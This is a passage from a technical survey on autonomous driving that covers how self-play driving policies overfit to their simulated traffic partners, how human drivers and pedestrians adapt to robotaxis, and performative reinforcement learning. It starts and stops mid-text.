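To reduce these losses, Lanctot and colleagues trained each policy against a mixture of others. They used ten levels, training each level against policies from its own level and those below. This resembles level-k reasoning, except that a level-k driver prepares only for the level directly beneath. On the three laser tag maps, the losses fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. On the largest map, five levels did almost as well as ten, while three left a loss of 24.6%, so a few varied partners gave most of the benefit.

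### Overfitting to traffic that never learns

Self-play is not the only way to overfit to other drivers. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, the paper that introduced the simulator, trained one set of policies among cars on log replay and another among IDM cars, then tested both sets in both kinds of traffic. They used a deep Q-network and a reward that only penalized collisions and leaving the road. The table gives the share of scenes with a collision, averaged over three training runs:

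| Trained with | Tested with log replay | Tested with IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| IDM | 25.15% | 6.50% |

The IDM-trained policies collided nearly four times as often when the other cars were replayed and did not brake for them. The replay-trained policies also collided more often with replayed cars, but only 1.8 times as often, so replayed cars are harder to avoid whatever the training. The rest of the increase probably comes from the training. Fu and colleagues explain that IDM cars stop for the ego vehicle, so it has little incentive to learn to avoid collisions.

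The replay-trained policies also did better in IDM traffic than the policies trained in it. If the IDM-trained policies had merely specialized in IDM cars, they should have done better there, so this result fits the explanation that IDM traffic is a forgiving training environment. The difference is small, though, and all these policies were crude, covering 1.6 to 2.2 times the distance the human driver covered in the same scene.

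### Eight kinds of traffic

The most thorough cross-test of driving policies so far is BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues published in May 2026. It runs in PufferDrive, a fast simulator built for self-play, and uses two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. One set is a random sample, and the other contains the scenes with the highest interaction scores. The score gives the most weight to how many other road users' recorded paths crossed the ego vehicle's, and it is halved if the ego vehicle could reach its goal without turning or changing lanes.

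The other cars can follow any of eight traffic models. Three are log replay, IDM and SMART, a model that imitates recorded driving. The fourth is a plain self-play policy, trained with PPO and rewarded only for reaching goals and avoiding collisions and road edges. The remaining four use a separate self-play network with reward conditioning, which can make the cars drive aggressively, normally, cautiously or in a mixture of the three styles. The aggressive setting has a low penalty for crashing and none for harsh acceleration. The cautious setting penalizes both heavily and requires the car to reach its goal at under 5 m/s.

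Distelzweig and colleagues also tested the plain self-play policy as a planner. It had trained for 100 billion steps, which took about 20 hours on eight GPUs. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort, pointing along the lane and staying near its centre.

These are the results in the interactive scenes for the self-play policy, for PDM-Closed (the hand-written planner) and for SMART acting as a planner:

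| Traffic | Self-play: score | PDM-Closed: score | Self-play: at-fault collisions | PDM-Closed: at-fault collisions | SMART: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.53 | 29.06 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Aggressive | 58.44 | 33.98 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Normal | 54.05 | 29.55 | 3.4% | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| Mixture | 51.46 | 24.55 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| SMART | 48.50 | 30.43 | 4.6% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
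| IDM | 46.69 | 23.99 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Cautious | 44.34 | 16.54 | 5.9% | 1.0% | 15.3% |
| Log replay | 38.81 | 20.60 | 21.2% | 3.1% | 8.7% |

The self-play policy hit IDM cars eight times as often as it hit copies of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested versions saved throughout training. The collision rate with copies stayed near zero, while the rate with IDM cars stayed about ten times as high and did not steadily fall. The gap was even wider for a second policy, whose reward also covered factors such as comfort and lane-keeping. The researchers conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners and that more training does not fix this.

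### What the score table can support

The scores alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. The self-play policy's score falls 35%, from 59.53 among copies of itself to 38.81 in log replay. PDM-Closed's score falls 29% between the same two settings, from 29.06 to 20.60, and it cannot have overfitted to self-play cars because it is a rule-based planner that was never trained. With IDM traffic in place of log replay, the self-play policy's score falls 22% and PDM-Closed's falls 17%. Most of the self-play policy's drop could therefore reflect traffic that is harder for any planner.

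But the two planners fail in different ways. With replayed cars, the self-play policy reaches its goal in 33 fewer scenes per hundred, and at-fault collisions account for about 21 of those. PDM-Closed reaches its goal in about nine fewer, and collisions account for only two of those. It mostly fails by waiting until time runs out. A benchmark that scores both collisions and timeouts as zero hides this difference, which would matter a great deal on a real road. The case for overfitting has to rest mainly on the collision rates.

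Collision rates make PDM-Closed look better than it is, because even among self-play cars it reached its goal in only 31% of the interactive scenes, and a car that spends most of its time waiting has few chances to hit anything. SMART is a useful second comparison because it moves more and learned by imitating people, without self-play. Its at-fault collisions rise about fourfold, from 3.5% among self-play cars to 14.3% among IDM cars. A similar effect could explain a good part of the self-play policy's eightfold rise, with overfitting adding a factor of perhaps two.

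The random scenes weaken the IDM comparison further. In these scenes, the self-play policy's at-fault collision rate rises from 0.3% among copies of itself to 1.4% among IDM cars. The rate for PDM-Closed, which was never trained, rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, a proportionally larger increase. Both increases are about ten collisions per thousand scenes. So in ordinary driving, IDM traffic provides no clear evidence that the self-play policy overfits to its training partners.

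Log replay provides the strongest evidence. In the interactive scenes, collisions rise about 42-fold for the self-play policy but only about threefold for the other two planners. But the size of the effect depends on the test. In one test by Cornelisse and colleagues, a similar policy they had trained without human data had at-fault collisions in 3.8% of scenes with IDM traffic and 4.9% with replayed traffic. The corresponding figures in BehaviorBench are 4.0% and 21.2%.

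The results with aggressive and cautious drivers help show what the self-play policy had overfitted to. The aggressive drivers come from a separately trained network, yet the self-play policy hit them in only 0.9% of scenes. If it had learned an arbitrary private convention, as the laser tag agents seem to have done, an unfamiliar driver's style should not have helped it avoid collisions. It had much more trouble with cautious drivers, although they were trying harder to avoid crashes. The self-play policy's reward had no term for comfort, so it trained among brisk drivers and seems to have learned to expect others to keep moving or get out of the way.

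### Letting rules and learning take turns

PDM-Closed and the self-play policy have nearly opposite weaknesses, so Distelzweig and colleagues combined them. At each step, the hybrid planner predicts that every other car will keep its current velocity for four seconds. It then uses IDM with different target speeds to generate 15 candidate plans, and scores each for safety, progress and comfort. If any plan scores above zero, the planner follows the best one.

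If every candidate would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over. The planner simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the one with the best result. The rules therefore handle routine driving, and the learned policy is used where the rules would keep the car waiting forever.

In interactive scenes with IDM traffic, the hybrid had an at-fault collision rate of 0.5%, compared with 4.0% for the self-play policy, but it reached its goal less often (67% of scenes instead of 80%). It scored highest of the five planners in all eight kinds of traffic on the random scenes and in seven of eight on the interactive scenes. The exception was traffic made up of copies of the self-play policy, where the self-play policy scored 0.16 points higher than the hybrid.

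The hybrid still caused collisions in 14.6% of interactive scenes with log replay. Its score fell by 30% when replayed cars took the place of self-play ones, much like the scores of its two parts. In the interactive scenes, simulating the policy's actions for more than a second lowered the score. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that other cars will not react, which makes the planner too cautious. So checking the policy's actions makes it safer with unfamiliar drivers, but the check treats those drivers as moving obstacles.

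### Practising the failures

Some apparent trouble with unfamiliar drivers may be indecision that would occur with any driver. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from a reward-conditioned self-play policy trained for 100 billion steps. Most of the policy's remaining failures were timeouts, in which it kept yielding or stayed stuck opposite another car. More self-play mainly repeated the same failures.

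When a drive fails, their method rewinds the simulation to the last point before the policy's own estimates of how well the drive was going dropped too far. The same network then drives on from there under five reward settings, from cautious to aggressive. A retry counts as a success only if the car reaches its goal and causes no new or earlier accident for any other vehicle. If the retry succeeds again with fresh randomness, the policy learns to make the same choices under its normal setting.

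This took 1 billion further steps, 1% of the original training, and gave the best published scores on BehaviorBench in all eight kinds of traffic. The extra training was still all self-play, so the policy improved among IDM cars, SMART cars and replayed cars without having trained with them. This suggests that overfitting to training partners does not explain every point lost with unfamiliar drivers. But a timeout lowers the BehaviorBench score as much as a crash does, so safety did not necessarily improve as much as the score.

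### A self-play driver for one city

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu in Estonia want to put a self-play policy in a real car. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), they trained two networks on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They mostly followed GIGAFLOW's method, including its random reward weights, but used one GPU and networks about a tenth the size. They then tested both networks on CARLA and Waymax.

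On CARLA's three sets of routes, the networks had driving scores between 17 and 30, while GIGAFLOW had scored above 90. The better network lost points at red lights and stop signs and by taking wrong turns. It hit other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, so unfamiliar drivers were not the main reason for its lower scores. In 84% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line, which CARLA penalizes but their training had not. In the other 16%, the car had learned to drive around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

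The two networks had more trouble with other drivers in Waymax, where IDM controls the other cars. They collided in 2.2% and 4.3% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW. In 14% of the 56 failures examined, the ego vehicle hit a car that had braked, and in 11% it moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. Sisask and colleagues, who examined the failures, conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. This is reasonable, but the two groups contain only about 14 cases, and more of the failures involved hitting the edge of the road.

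The policy showed signs of the same habit in CARLA. It sometimes pulled out to pass a slower car while another car was approaching from the front. The policy's car and the oncoming car braked in time, but then neither moved again. In self-play, an oncoming copy of the policy has a reason to find a way out because it is rewarded for reaching its own goal, but CARLA's scripted cars stay where they are.

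A policy can avoid collisions with copies of itself and still be a bad match for human drivers. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, both driven by the same policy, with a line where the side-road car should give way. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter. Copies can settle priority this way because they share a policy, but a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

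### Separately trained partners

Wang and colleagues applied Lanctot's test to driving. Using NOMAD, their anchored self-play method for moving a policy to a new city, they trained five policies with different random seeds and tested all 25 pairings. In the move from Boston to Singapore, policies from different runs did as well together as policies from the same run. At the checkpoint with the highest success rate, for instance, policies in both kinds of pairing reached their goals 94.3% of the time.

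Wang and colleagues credit the human anchor, which pulls every run toward the same style of driving. This is plausible, but they paired only anchored policies, so the test cannot show whether unanchored ones would have clashed. Success rate is also an insensitive measure of such clashes. After adaptation, only 0.7% of drives involved a collision, while 6.5% ran out of time. Clashing conventions could have doubled the collisions and lowered the success rate by less than one point, which is within the normal variation between runs.

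When the other cars replayed logged driving instead, success fell in every city Wang and colleagues tried. They suggest that the policy had learned to rely on other cars cooperating in merges and yields, which replayed cars cannot do because they don't react. The adapted policies still did much better than the unadapted ones.

Policies had more trouble with new roads than with new drivers. A policy trained by self-play only in Boston did somewhat better in Singapore than one trained purely by imitation, but much worse than one trained by self-play on Singapore's map. Much of what a policy learns in self-play seems to be specific to the roads it trains on.

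### Why GIGAFLOW did better

GIGAFLOW drove well among IDM cars that it had never trained with. Its collision rate on Waymax was 0.43%, measured on Waymo's validation scenes. BehaviorBench drew its random sample from the same source, and there the plain self-play policy had at-fault collisions with IDM cars in 1.4% of scenes. GIGAFLOW's rate is lower even though it includes collisions that were not its fault, but the comparison is rough because the simulators and the versions of IDM differ.

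The projects differ in several ways at once. The driving times below follow from the number of steps and the length of each step, except for Sisask and colleagues, who give theirs directly:

| | Simulated driving | Varied rewards | Roads used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | About 9,500 years | Yes | Eight maps in 128 distorted versions |
| BehaviorBench's plain self-play policy | About 320 years | No | Real streets |
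| Sisask and colleagues | 57 and 630 years | Yes | One city |
| Wang and colleagues | About 3 years | No, but a human anchor | The destination city |

Scale is the most obvious difference, but it is probably not enough by itself. BehaviorBench's policy stopped improving among IDM cars long before 100 billion steps, and training it ten times longer with the same cars would not have exposed it to other kinds of driver. In Tartu, the network trained on 57 years of experience collided half as often on Waymax as the one trained on 630 years, although the two also had different designs. Sisask and colleagues tried larger networks in early experiments and found little benefit.

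Distelzweig and colleagues credit varied rewards, which fill the training traffic with many styles of driver. The Tartu experiment shows that varied rewards are not sufficient, because its policy still ran into cars that braked even though its traffic contained plenty of reckless drivers. Drivers with almost no penalty for crashing took part in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include one.

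GIGAFLOW's defective drivers, especially those that braked hard for no reason, may matter more than the descriptions suggest. A policy that trains among such drivers has to leave room for a sudden stop, whatever goals it infers for the other car. Random braking therefore gives it practice for situations that other policies handled badly. BehaviorBench's policy had trouble with hesitant drivers but not with aggressive ones, and the Tartu policies hit cars that slowed down.

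Training on a wider variety of roads also helped. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut at-fault collisions with IDM cars from 42.8% to 3.8% without any human data. Most of that gain came by 10,000 scenes, after which the rate levelled off. Familiar roads explain part of GIGAFLOW's lead over the Tartu policies in CARLA, since it had trained on altered versions of CARLA's towns, but it also led on Waymax, where the streets were new to both.

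Designers can also add the unfamiliar drivers to the training traffic. The self-play version of *DriveZero* trained with four IDM cars alongside copies of itself, and it scored about equally well with IDM and log replay. This is a simple form of Lanctot's remedy, but it means IDM can no longer test how the policy copes with drivers it has not met.

The evidence that GIGAFLOW copes with unfamiliar drivers is more limited than its abstract suggests. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write there that it drove "amidst human drivers" in recorded scenes, but in those tests people supplied the starting positions and IDM controlled the other cars' acceleration and braking. They did not test it among cautious self-play drivers or SMART cars. Retraining GIGAFLOW's policy without the varied rewards, the faulty drivers or the varied maps in turn, and comparing each version with the original on BehaviorBench,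 would show which of these features its performance depends on.

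## Whether people change their driving around automated cars

Cross-tests vary the drivers a policy meets, but none of those simulated drivers changes its habits because of the policy, as real drivers might. Training in fixed traffic assumes that people's habits stay roughly the same once the cars are on the road. That assumption is safe for a single merge, but someone who meets robotaxis every day can learn how they behave and start to rely on it.

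### The case that people will exploit cautious cars

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) summarized the best-known argument that people will change their behavior. His journal article *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (in print in 2018) makes the argument at length. He treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken in which the pedestrian has far more to lose than the driver. Pedestrians therefore give way on most streets, even when the law gives them priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, and it obeys the law, so a pedestrian can step out and make it stop.

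Millard-Ball's summary ranks the outcomes in words, but it is easy to add illustrative numbers. Let T be what the pedestrian gains by crossing at once, C the cost of being hit, and ε the probability that the car fails to stop. Crossing beats waiting when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,T > \varepsilon\, C, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{T}{T+C}$$

Suppose crossing immediately instead of waiting saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and the pedestrian would give up 10 million seconds (about four months) to avoid being hit. The pedestrian crosses only if the risk of being hit is below one in a million. They would wait for a human driver who overlooks one person in 100,000, but cross in front of an automated car that overlooks one in 10 million.

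The argument holds only if the pedestrian recognizes the car as automated and believes it will stop, the car has room to brake, and the police don't punish people for stepping out. Local custom matters too. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, pedestrians in Manhattan already assert their right of way and drivers expect it, so automated cars would change behavior less there than where pedestrians usually wait.

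In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) built a related game with explicit payoffs for a cyclist at a crossing. The cyclist gets 20 for riding across if the vehicle stops and −500 if it hits them. Giving way to a human driver is worth 8 if the driver goes and 6 if the driver stops. In the mixed equilibrium, human drivers keep going 7 times in 261, which gives the cyclist the same expected payoff from riding out as from giving way. The cyclist rides out in front of about 6% of human drivers and every automated car, because automated cars always stop.

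With these payoffs, if half the vehicles are automated, the cyclist rides out more often, in 53% of encounters, but collisions halve from 0.17% of encounters to 0.085%. This reduction depends on the assumption that automated cars never fail to stop.

Michieli and Badia also consider a fine of 15 for crossing without priority, after which their cyclist gives way. But they also raise the payoff for giving way to a stopped automated car from 3 to 15. With the fine alone, riding out in front of a car that stops would still be worth 5, compared with 3 for giving way, so the cyclist would have no reason to change.

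Real robotaxis do not always stop for pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. A pedestrian with that experience has less reason to step out in front of one.

### How people cut in on and follow automated cars

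Drivers can take advantage of a cautious car by cutting in front of it. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in Waymo's public recordings. They compared human drivers who cut in front of the recording car with human drivers who cut in front of other cars nearby:

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of another car |
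|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap to the car behind | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The median gap that drivers left when cutting in was 2 m shorter in front of a Waymo. The difference was still 1.7 m when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cut-ins at similar speeds. Drivers may expect a Waymo to make room, but if they were simply exploiting this, the closest cut-ins should not have been rarer in front of a Waymo, as they were. The cars cutting in were also typically faster than the Waymo. Alhuraish and colleagues describe this as a higher closing speed, but a faster car in front is pulling away, so the gap grows. At the median speeds, the gap in front of the Waymo would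 make up the 2 m difference in a little over two seconds.

Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could arise because the Waymo itself leaves more space ahead. Their measurements also seem inconsistent. The median of the smallest separation during the lane change is 12.1 m for the Waymo, which is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry, even though they define the lane change to include that moment. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or measure something else.

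*Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) warns that the dataset's accuracy can't be independently validated and that its automated driving is out of date. It is also unclear whether a person or software was driving the recording car. Cornelisse and colleagues treat its path as expert human driving, while Alhuraish and colleagues treat it as automated. If people drove some of these cars, part of the difference must come from the cars' appearance or from the way trained test drivers drive.

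Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, applied game theory to 7,636 lane changes from the same dataset. They classified each driver as cooperative or not, using features such as how long the lane change took and how sharply the car crossed the line. Then they estimated payoffs that would explain those choices. In a social dilemma, cooperating helps both drivers but leaves the cooperator open to exploitation. The driver changing lanes faced such a dilemma in about 4% of cases, and the driver behind did in about 11%. Very few of these dilemmas were games of chicken.

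This suggests that Millard-Ball's game describes most lane changes poorly. However, the data include only completed lane changes. They leave out drivers who gave up because the next car closed the gap, and a game of chicken would be easiest to see in those cases. Chung and colleagues present the work mainly as a method because they too distrust the data's accuracy.

Research on how people follow automated cars is more consistent. According to a summary by Chung and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues analyzed recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft and found that people keep shorter and steadier time gaps behind an automated car than behind a human driver. *MetaFollower* (2024) also reports shorter gaps and steadier driving in Waymo's data, though Alhuraish and colleagues cite an analysis of Waymo data that found less steady driving. People may keep shorter gaps because they trust a car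 that brakes smoothly, without wanting to take advantage of it.

### Experiments with drivers and pedestrians

Chung and colleagues describe several small experiments, in which researchers at least know who or what is driving. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested 18 drivers, who accepted smaller gaps around an automated car than around human-driven ones. Mahdinia and colleagues had nine people follow an automated car and found that it could make traffic steadier and lower the risk of a crash. Zhao and colleagues' result is the most informative. Their drivers behaved differently behind an automated car only when they could see that it was automated, so they were responding to what they believed about automated cars and not just to how the car moved.

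In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni (a different Soni) and Fox (2026) tested a car that does not always yield. Its controller uses a game called Sequential Chicken, in which the car and the pedestrian repeatedly choose to go fast or slow as they approach the same point. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither ever becomes certain to. Unlike a car that always yields, this car therefore keeps a small but real threat of going first.

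Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the car 20 times. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 m/s and the pedestrians had to take tiny steps. Pedestrians went first in 57% of conflicts and the car in 43%. These shares are weak evidence of how bold people are, because the experimenter started the car closer after a pedestrian went first and further away after the car went first, which pushes the result toward an even split.

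Almost no pedestrians had yielded when they were 4 m from the meeting point, and nearly all had by the time they reached it, as the model predicts. But in the best-fitting version of the model, they valued avoiding a collision at only three seconds of their time. Soni and Fox suggest that at such low speeds people were partly avoiding the discomfort of getting too close.

The operator had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the operator, and would not have been so aggressive without that safeguard. The number is small, but it is direct evidence for Millard-Ball's mechanism, since these people pushed harder because they were sure something would stop the car.

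Game theory can still overstate how consistently people respond to incentives. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and studied 32 pairs of people. Behavior varied greatly between pairs and did not match the Nash equilibrium. If pedestrians vary this much, their behavior would probably change gradually as automated cars became common, with some people taking advantage of the cars early and others never doing so.

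### Reacting to a strange car or learning about it

A driver who has never heard of robotaxis may still cut in front of one because it leaves a large gap. This driver is reacting to unusual driving and would do the same to any car that left such a gap. A driver who has learned about robotaxis responds to the same gap differently on the hundredth encounter than on the first, and a traffic model with fixed behavior cannot represent that change.

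None of the field data above can separate the two. Waymo's recordings last nine to twenty seconds and do not follow the same driver across encounters. Zhao and colleagues' experiment rules out a pure reaction to the car's movements, but their drivers could have got their beliefs from the news. Soni and Fox had 20 crossings from each person and could in principle compare early ones with late ones, but they pooled them in their analysis.

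Chung and colleagues simulated repeated lane changes using the payoffs they had estimated, and cooperation increased over time regardless of the share of automated cars. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, a Changing Lanes commentary, predicts the opposite, that pedestrians, cyclists and delivery drivers will each discover that robotaxis give way, until traffic comes to a standstill. Neither claim is based on observing people learn. The simulation takes its payoffs from single encounters and assumes that drivers gradually shift toward the choices with higher payoffs, and the commentary offers no data.

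### What has happened in robotaxi cities

Reports from cities with robotaxis show better signs of learning, though they are anecdotal. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver explains that she noticed Waymos wait longer at stop signs, so she now goes first even when it isn't her turn. She posted a video about it, so others could learn the trick without meeting a Waymo. Some people have other motives. Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) describes laughing cyclists who held up a Waymo by weaving in front of it.

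Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found the cars too ready to yield, and one complained of constant hard braking when other drivers changed lanes or overtook. These complaints show that other drivers' manoeuvres can make rides in cautious cars less comfortable, but not that those drivers behave differently around robotaxis.

Operators can also change the cars. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, where one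 had left her stuck behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they drive as well as an Uber driver.

The change is not evidence that people had adapted to the cars, because Ludwick did not say that anyone had been exploiting them, and a car can get stuck behind a delivery truck without anyone taking advantage of it. People may have to adapt to the change, though. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front, which took him "off guard", and he concluded that the company had changed the programming. He had evidently formed expectations about how Waymos behave, and a software update had made them wrong. For the same reason, recordings of people around the older, more passive cars may have become a poor guide to how people behave around the updated ones.

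### When deploying a policy changes what it was trained for

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give automated cars as an example of a general problem. A policy is "performative" if deploying it changes the environment. Let V(π′; π) be the value of running policy π′ among people who have adapted to policy π. Two kinds of policy then matter:

$$\pi_P \in \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi;\pi), \qquad \pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\pi_S)$$

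The performatively optimal policy π_P gets the most reward once people have adapted to it. The performatively stable policy π_S is the best response to people who have adapted to it, so retraining against them would not improve it. In ordinary reinforcement learning people don't adapt, so the two definitions coincide.

The natural way to handle adaptation is to retrain. The operator deploys a policy, lets people adapt, collects new data, trains the best policy for how people now behave, and deploys it. If this process converges, the result is a stable policy.

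In the merge, suppose main-road drivers dislike automated cars pushing in and close the gap more often as the cars do it more. (An earlier example assumed the opposite, that they get used to it.) If the cars go with probability θ, a fraction q = 0.95 − 0.1θ of drivers eventually yields, and going is worth

$$11q-10 = 0.45-1.1\,\theta$$

The recordings come from before the cars arrived, when 95% of drivers yielded. In that data, going has an average reward of 0.45, so the trained policy always goes. Drivers adapt to the cars until only 85% yield, and the average reward for going falls to -0.65. The operator retrains on the new data and gets a policy that always waits. Drivers then return to yielding 95% of the time, and the next retraining produces a policy that always goes. This cycle continues indefinitely, even though each policy is the best one for the data it was trained on.

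This problem has a stable policy, in which the car goes 41% of the time. About 91% of drivers then yield, and going and waiting are both worth zero, so there is no advantage in changing the policy. But going only 20% of the time keeps more drivers willing to yield and earns 0.046 per encounter, the most that any policy can. Retraining would never stay at that policy. With 93% of drivers yielding, going looks worth 0.225, so the next policy would be to go every time, which would make drivers less willing to yield and going no longer worthwhile.

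Mandal and colleagues make retraining settle by adding a penalty that discourages extreme policies. In the merge, one can subtract (λ/2)(θ² + (1 − θ)²) from the reward, and each round of retraining then gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.45-1.1\,\theta_{\text{old}}}{2\lambda}$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The process converges if λ is above 0.55. With λ = 1, the probability of going runs from 1 to 0.18, 0.63, 0.38 and 0.52, and settles at 0.47. That policy loses 0.03 per encounter, so it is slightly worse than always waiting. The penalty bought stability at the expense of reward.

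*Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced these ideas for ordinary prediction, shows that retraining converges when the response to each new model is weak enough. For reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues prove convergence when

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

Here S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to a change in behavior. With only 100 states and a discount factor γ of 0.99, λ must exceed 1.2 trillion times (2ε_r + 500ε_p). Unless people barely respond, a penalty that large would far outweigh the reward. Retraining may well settle with a much smaller penalty, as it does in the merge, but the theorem gives no practical guarantee for a task as large as driving.

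*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithm proven to reach the performatively optimal policy instead of a stable one. The algorithm tries slightly different policies, measures the reward for each after the environment has responded, and moves toward the better ones. At the merge, going 42% of the time gives a reward of −0.005 and going 40% of the time gives 0.004, so the algorithm would keep lowering the probability toward 20%. The proof again needs a penalty that is strong compared with the environment's response, and the policy is optimal for the penalized reward. On real roads, an operator would also have to deploy two versions for each comparison, presumably in separate cities, for long enough that people adapted to both.

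When drivers adapt slowly, the results of retraining are harder to interpret. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) studies the case where the environment depends on its own past as well as on the current policy, which is closer to how habits change. Suppose the share of drivers who yield has fallen only from 95% to 92% a month after the cars arrive. Going still earns 0.12, so retraining again produces the policy that always goes, even though the share is still falling toward 85%.

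### What self-play can foresee

Reactive simulation doesn't solve this problem. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes simulated traffic that reacts naturally to the company's car. A simulated driver can brake when the Waymo swerves, but doesn't learn from this that Waymos give way, and so doesn't drive differently around them the next day.

Because drivers in self-play learn, self-play can reveal that a driving habit is open to exploitation. If some simulated cars always gave way at merges and the others could recognize them, the others would learn to take advantage, and designers would see the problem before it appeared on real roads. But simulated drivers usually can't tell which cars have the habit. GIGAFLOW's policy cannot see other drivers' reward weights or remember what they did a moment ago, so it has little means of identifying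 the cautious ones, whereas people can recognize a robotaxi by the sensors on its roof.

Simulated drivers also adapt to maximize the rewards their designers gave them. A reward for reaching goals would not produce the behavior of the cyclists who held up a Waymo for fun. Unlike drivers in self-play, people in a city face a policy that stays the same between software releases, and they have months to find its weaknesses.

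Engineers could simulate drivers learning to exploit an automated car. They would freeze the car's policy, make the car recognizable to the other simulated drivers, and train those drivers against it, using an anchor policy to keep them close to human driving. A weak anchor would allow severe exploitation and a strong one only mild changes, so engineers could vary its strength to test the car's policy against a range of adapted populations. To find out which of those populations is realistic, they would need to know how the same people drive on their first, tenth and hundredth encounters with a robotaxi.

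## What each choice does for safety

Until someone collects that data, developers have to release cars that may mispredict other drivers. The kind of error depends largely on the traffic used to train the policy and on the assumptions about people built into its planner.

A policy trained among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) learns that others brake in time, for example when it cuts in and avoids a crash only because the car behind reacts at once. On a real road, the driver behind may be looking at a phone and brake too late. Tests that count only at-fault collisions can easily miss this failure, because the result is a rear-end collision, which is usually attributed to the car behind.

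A self-play policy learns to rely on cooperation from drivers who share its habits, and this reliance caused trouble for the Tartu policies. An explicit driver model can lead the ego vehicle to pressure other drivers by pulling across when the model predicts that they will give way. One of Fisac and colleagues' simulated merges ended in a collision for this reason.

Log replay and planners that treat other cars as moving obstacles can teach the opposite mistake. The other cars never make room for the ego vehicle, so it waits for a gap that may not come. Standing still on a ramp isn't safe either, because drivers behind may hit the car or swerve around it. People can also learn to take advantage of a car that always waits.

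A small difference in how often other drivers yield during training can determine whether a policy pushes in or stands still. At the merge, going has a higher expected reward than waiting only if more than about 91% of drivers yield, so a policy trained where 95% yield always goes, and one trained where 85% yield always waits. If 90% of real drivers yield, the first policy crashes in one merge out of ten and the second never merges.

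### Why better forecasts do not unfreeze a robot

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied robots that freeze in crowds. Once a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planner finds every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a way through usually exists. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every robot designed to move through crowds before 2010 used a "predict-then-act" design, which forecasts where people will go and then plans a path around the forecasts.

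The usual explanation for freezing was uncertainty. A forecast of a pedestrian's position gets vaguer with every second, and soon the areas where people might be cover the whole floor. More precise forecasts should then free the robot. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that they would not. Let $f^R$ be the robot's path, $f^1,\dots,f^n$ the paths of $n$ people, $z$ the observations so far, and $c$ a cost that rises with the length of the robot's path and with collisions. The planner looks for the path that minimizes

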